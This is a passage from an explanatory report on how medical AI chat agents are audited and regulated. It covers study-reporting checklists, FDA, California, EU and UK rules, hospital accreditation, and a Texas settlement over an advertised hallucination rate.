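- who paid for the audit, and the raters' ties to the operator or developer

It can be hard for outsiders to establish which model version a service uses. Wang and colleagues could not verify which models ChatGPT and Copilot were using when they tested them. Yu and colleagues published a table of versions, dates and settings, but DeepSeek did not disclose which variant answered the questions. An operator that buys access from a developer can make disclosure of the version a condition of the contract.

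### Three reporting guidelines

Researchers have written checklists to reduce such omissions. The checklists apply to published studies rather than live services, but auditors can use them too.

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice. Researchers using it have to identify the model and version, give the questions and explain how they were developed. They also have to state when, where and how they asked the chatbot those questions, and how they defined and judged a good answer. Wang and colleagues followed CHART, as did Yu and colleagues.

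TRIPOD-LLM covers the development, adjustment and evaluation of language models in health care. Its requirements depend on the type of study and include information about the data and prompts, how people assessed the output, and how well the model did on the specific task.

DECIDE-AI best fits studies such as those of Mo and AMIE because it covers the early use of AI decision support with real patients. Researchers who follow it have to describe who used the system and how they were trained, how the system fitted into the work, what changed during the study (such as AMIE's change of model after 50 chats), and which errors and harms occurred.

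These checklists improve how a study is reported, but a well-reported study can still be poorly designed. Wang and colleagues, for example, followed CHART and reported that their raters knew which chatbot they were judging. Readers can allow for this weakness, but it still affects the results.

### American rules on medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. The law exempts some decision-support software, but only if it is for health professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. CITI Program, a training provider, summarises the FDA's January 2026 guidance as treating decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". An agent that gives patients personal medical advice is therefore much more likely to be a device than one that books appointments.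 A tool that drafts replies for doctors may qualify for the exemption.

Device manufacturers must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to the federal rule in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals also have reporting duties, but the definition of "device user facility" in MDCPP's copy of the rule excludes physicians' offices, which run many patient chat services.

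Manufacturers have to report only the incidents they learn about, so incident reports are a poor guide to the safety of chat advice if nobody looks for errors.

The FDA is considering closer supervision of generative AI and published a discussion paper in August 2026, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. The agency asks whether tools for patients carry greater risks because patients are less able to judge an answer. Its ideas include repeated testing after a product is on sale and periodic review of samples by clinicians. Independent third parties could also run some of the tests before approval. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty at approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

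That trade would be reasonable for a chat agent only if the monitoring could find rare errors, which requires samples of the size described above. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so it changes nothing for now. By November, the agency had received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance because, the groups argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. Both developers and the clinics or insurers that use the tools need duties, because developers know the model best but only the clinic or insurer can see how its own patients use it and what happens to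 them.

### California's laws

Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health. The message must also explain how to reach a person. According to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), the notice must stay on screen throughout a chat, and facilities may face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

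AB 3030's disclosure rule exempts messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed, as *State Member Board Briefs* (2025) explains. A hospital can therefore send AI drafts without a notice once a doctor or nurse has approved them. An arrangement like Mo's would probably need the notice, because patients saw each message before a doctor did. The exemption doesn't depend on the quality of the review, so a nurse who only skims a draft still removes the need for a notice. The law doesn't require monitoring or an audit.

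Two more laws take effect on 1 January 2027. AB 1979 prohibits health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that legally requires a licence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). A clinic that let an agent diagnose patients without any clinician would probably break this law. But the summary of the law gives no standard for how quickly or thoroughly a clinician must review the agent's work, so auditors could help to show whether clinicians are actually supervising it.

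Under SB 503, developers and providers must make reasonable efforts to identify software that aids clinical decisions and has a foreseeable risk of biased effects, and to reduce those effects. Developers must also give providers documents on how they evaluated the software and how to monitor it. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* predicts that providers will welcome this, because developers have generally been unwilling to share such information. The documents would also help auditors. The law probably covers an agent like AMIE, which suggests diagnoses to clinicians, but it is less clear whether it covers an agent that advises only patients.

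A third bill, AB 2575, would have gone further by requiring providers to give staff written notice of how a decision support system was validated and maintained, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). It would also have barred developers and providers from arguing in court that they were not liable because a clinician had failed to override the software. Opponents warned of unworkable disclosure requirements and perverse incentives. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, as Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports.

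### European and British rules

EU law requires manufacturers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually also needs approval from a notified body, an organisation that national authorities designate to check manufacturers. The notified body audits the manufacturer's procedures and documents, which differs from scoring a random sample of the service's chats.

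These duties apply only if the software counts as a device, which depends largely on the purpose the manufacturer gives it. Alan states in its terms of use that Mo provides no diagnoses or treatment recommendations. Such wording can affect a product's legal status, but regulators can also consider its advertising.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements on record-keeping, human oversight and monitoring for medical AI that a notified body must assess. They were originally due to apply from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028.

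In Great Britain, manufacturers of medical devices must also monitor their products and report serious incidents to the regulator, under rules that became stricter in June 2025. In England, two further standards apply to health software in the National Health Service: DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that use the software. Both require a clinical safety officer, a log of hazards and a written case that the risks are acceptable. The officer usually works for the manufacturer or organisation being checked, so this is a structured internal check rather than an outside audit.

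### Hospital accreditation

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends testing tools locally before use and monitoring them continuously, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Joint Commission, CHAI Provide Framework for AI Use in Clinical Settings*. It also covers reporting safety events. Yoo, Ratican and colleagues describe the guidance as non-binding in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*.

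In June 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification based on this guidance (Digital Health Insights, 2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman notes that the programme assesses an organisation's practices and does not certify individual AI products or uses. A hospital with a good oversight committee may therefore be certified even if no outsider has measured its chat agent's error rate.

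| Rules | Monitoring | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers must handle complaints | Required | FDA can inspect manufacturers |
| California AB 3030 and AB 1979 | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| California SB 503 | Reasonable efforts against bias | Not required | Not required |
| EU device law | Required | Required | Of the manufacturer, for most medical advice software |
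| British device rules and NHS standards | Required | Required | Of the manufacturer, for higher-risk devices |
| Joint Commission guidance and certification | Recommended | Recommended | Voluntary, of the organisation |

None of these rules requires an outsider to read a random sample of an agent's conversations and compare them with staff conversations. An operator that wants such an audit has to arrange it, and insurers or hospitals that buy an agent could demand an audit in the contract.

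### An enforcement case over an error rate

One American case shows how a regulator can act on accuracy claims without special AI rules. In September 2024, the attorney general of Texas announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff rather than chatting with patients. The company had advertised a rate of severe hallucinations below one in 100,000, and the attorney general alleged that its accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have deceived hospitals. The company denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

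To support such a claim with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations. A hospital that reads a similar claim about a chat agent should ask how many conversations people checked, who checked them and what they counted as severe.
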